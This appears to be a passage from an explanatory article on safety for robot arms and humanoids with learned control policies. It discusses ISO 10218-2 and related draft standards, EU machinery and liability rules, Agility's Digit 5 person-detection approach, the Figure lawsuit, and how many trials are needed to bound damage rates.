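Manufacturers have long sold light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots". Zanella and colleagues warn that people may therefore believe such arms are inherently safe and neglect other protective measures. But an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can cut someone when it holds a sheet of steel.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 drops the term "collaborative robot". The trade magazine Packaging News quotes it as stating that the term "is not used in this document". Under the revision, only an application can qualify as collaborative. According to the automation equipment maker IDEC, the standard defines an application as the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting machinery.

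A learned policy does the job of a task program. If it counts as one under the standard, retraining it changes part of the application that the installer validated, even if the hardware stays the same. This is an inference from the definition, which engineers wrote for programmed robots.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes consumer products, medical uses, lifting people, and use in places open to the public. The standard would therefore not cover a household robot or a robot that lifts patients, even if it had the same arm and policy as a factory robot.

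### When the motions change

Suppose the jar-packing arm now runs on a learned policy. It usually approaches the carton at 0.25 m/s, as it did in the test. On one run a jar is slightly out of place and the arm approaches at 0.4 m/s, which raises the predicted force on a trapped hand from 137 N to 219 N. On another run a carton flap sticks up, and the arm swings around it, close to a shelf. The arm could trap a hand against the shelf, but nobody measured the force there because the programmed arm never went near it.

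Testing more points helps only partly, because the installer can't list every motion the policy might produce. Retraining the policy on new demonstrations with a larger jar may also change how the arm moves with the small one, since both sets of examples adjust the same network.

The installer could instead test the motions and forces allowed by limits set outside the learned policy. Suppose a safety controller caps the arm's speed at 0.25 m/s, keeps it inside a fixed space and ends any squeeze above a set force. The installer can then look for every surface in that space where the arm could trap someone, and test there at full permitted speed with the arm in the posture that gives it the most effective mass. The results would apply to any policy, including a retrained one, as long as the tool, workpieces, surroundings and limits stayed the same.

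This slows the robot down and also makes some of the policy's flexibility unusable. For example, a policy might be able to pick up a kitchen knife it has never encountered, but the test wouldn't cover an arm holding one.

### European rules in late 2026

The EU listed both parts of the revised ISO 10218 as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. Manufacturers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but those who do can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

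Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the directive in early 2027, according to *Built for the Real World*, an account by the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics of its safety work. As an EU regulation, it applies directly, without national laws to implement it. As adopted in 2023, it requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. The requirement concerns software that protects people, such as a network that detects them and stops the robot. It wouldn't apply to a policy that only handles objects, and it is less clear whether it would apply to a safety network that stays fixed after training.

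The limits for contact with people are also under revision. *Collaborative Safety*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 23 June 2025 and the number ISO/AWI 15066-1, where AWI means "approved work item", an early stage. The planned title covers contact with "robots or moving machine parts". This first part deals with biomechanical thresholds and data, so the committee could address the disagreement between the Mainz and Magdeburg measurements. The 2016 limits remain in use for now.

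Liability law applies after someone has been hurt. The law firm Foley Hoag's *Products Liability In Robotics* (The Legal 500, 2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly brings software and AI under strict liability. An injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

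According to the article, injured people will argue in American design-defect cases that a different sensor, motion planner or speed limit would have prevented the accident. The article recommends that companies record their safety trade-offs as they make them and decide in advance how long to keep sensor data and model outputs. For a learned policy, those records may be the only way to reconstruct why a robot arm moved as it did. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to test carefully, but it doesn't establish how much testing is enough.

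The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but amendments in June 2026 delayed some of them to December 2027 or August 2028.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but a two-legged robot may fall over without power. Agility's newest humanoid weighs 129 kg. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases 129 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 632 joules, over 1,000 times the 0.49 joules that SARA shield allows in a blunt contact with a hand.

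Existing standards do not cover this hazard. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when those robots move around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

The planned standard is ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, which means experts are still reviewing the text. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If that holds, the standard will appear around the middle of 2028. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN.

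The draft covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. Committees have yet to develop a second part, which will cover applications, so humanoids don't yet have a counterpart to ISO 10218-2, even in draft.

Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This would allow learned control, but someone will still have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a robot achieves those outcomes.

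### Agility's Digit 5

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without a cage. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5's predecessors had to stay behind physical barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, argues that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs plexiglass walls.

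Agility's account of its earlier models shows how hard it is to stop a humanoid safely. At first, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. They later moved the controller on board, where it can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. They also added a controlled stop that brings the robot to rest before cutting its power. Agility judged that these measures still couldn't guarantee people's safety, so it kept the barriers.

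Agility's Digit 5 robot adds AI software and sensors that detect people. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the robot can go around a person, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close. Sitting reduces the distance the robot could fall. Agility is building the detection system on a computer and safety software from NVIDIA.

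In October 2026 Agility also announced a partnership with FORT Robotics, a supplier of safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that give the robot information about its surroundings beyond what its own sensors detect. External sensors could detect a person hidden from the robot's cameras by a shelf.

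Agility defines its goal, "cooperative safety", as working in the same space as people at a safe distance without barriers. The claim therefore depends on detecting people and keeping away from them, not on how hard Digit 5 presses when it touches someone or whether its policy can distinguish a hand from a box.

Detection has to be extremely reliable to replace a wall. IBF Solutions explains that the previous edition of ISO 10218 usually required safety functions to meet performance level d. That level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can estimate this rate for a safety controller from data on how often its components fail. But a neural network can fail to detect a crouching worker even when no component has failed, so engineers can't use component data to estimate how often this happens.

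Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total, according to Claims Journal. Those hours are useful evidence about mechanical reliability and falls, but the robots were working behind barriers, so the hours can't show how well Digit 5 will detect people around it.

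Agility is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on using AI in safety functions. The company argues for measuring how often AI models fail and why, and for monitoring them after deployment in case their performance drifts. Both are sensible, but its account gives no failure rates for Digit 5.

The robot also isn't on general sale. techAU reports that Agility expects a CE mark, plans early access in the first half of 2027 and aims for general availability by the end of that year. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, describes the NVIDIA computer as part of a safety case that the company is still building. It is fair to describe the robot as designed to work safely near people, but premature to call it certified to do so.

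### The Figure lawsuit and the Unitree kick

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors.

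Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods. The press doesn't appear to have reported a ruling, settlement or dismissal since, so the status of the case is unclear and neither account is established. Even if the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel says, the cause could have been a learned policy, a controller fault or a broken part.

In 2026 a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, kicked a child while performing a routine. The incident shows that a moving robot can hurt bystanders within its reach. A barrier or an enforced distance would address that risk without making the robot more capable. The incident isn't evidence of a failure in learned manipulation, because the robot was not handling an object or regulating its force on one.

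### Building a safety argument

A manufacturer that wants to put a manipulator with learned behaviour near people has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Verified limits enforced outside the learned controller are the best starting point, because they apply even to motions nobody predicted and are closest to what industry already does. Anyone who claims to follow ISO 10218-2 for an application that relies on limiting contact force has to meet the standard's contact limits, whether the motion was programmed or learned.

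But those limits protect people, not objects, so a manufacturer also needs measured damage rates, counting failed attempts as well as completed tasks. The number of trials matters a great deal. If n independent trials produce no damage, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence:

| Trials without damage | Highest plausible damage rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
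| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A robot that handles 1,000 objects a day could still break one a day after passing 3,000 trials. Running 3 million trials at ten seconds each would take one robot nearly a year without a break. Inferring a breakage rate from trials also assumes that they resemble the robot's later work, so 3,000 trials with new wine glasses provide little evidence about how it will handle cracked ones.

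These numbers are more manageable if outside limits reliably keep contact with people below the level that causes injury, because the trials then mainly have to show that the robot rarely damages objects. A restaurant kitchen may accept one broken cup in 3,000, but not a broken finger at the same rate. Neither ISO 10218-2 nor the specification for contact measurements appears to require a damage rate for objects.

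Incident reports can reveal hazards that the trials missed. A report on a learned robot should include the policy version and the camera images, commands and measured forces from the moments before contact. Reports should also cover near misses, which are more common than injuries and show the same weaknesses. Workplace laws in many countries require employers to report serious injuries, whatever machine caused them, but generally don't require a report when a robot crushes a box or stops just short of someone's hand.

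Fault reporting is more developed for road vehicles. The Legal 500 article reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after a software fault made them disregard road-closure signs, and filed the recall with the US road-safety regulator. A fault in a policy shared by many manipulators could likewise affect all of them, so one operator's report could protect people at every other site.

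A robot needs to be retested after each update because a damage rate applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. A change that makes the robot better at opening jars may also make it squeeze them harder. The manufacturer could rerun a fixed set of trials, including objects and situations that caused earlier incidents, and compare the damage and peak forces with the old version's. It should also add new objects each time, or it may train the policy to pass the test.

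If the policy counts as part of the task program, ISO 10218-2's approach to validation implies a new assessment after retraining. The standard should require this explicitly and specify which changes call for new contact measurements. An update that stays within verified limits might need only new damage trials, while a new tool or a higher speed limit would also need new contact measurements.
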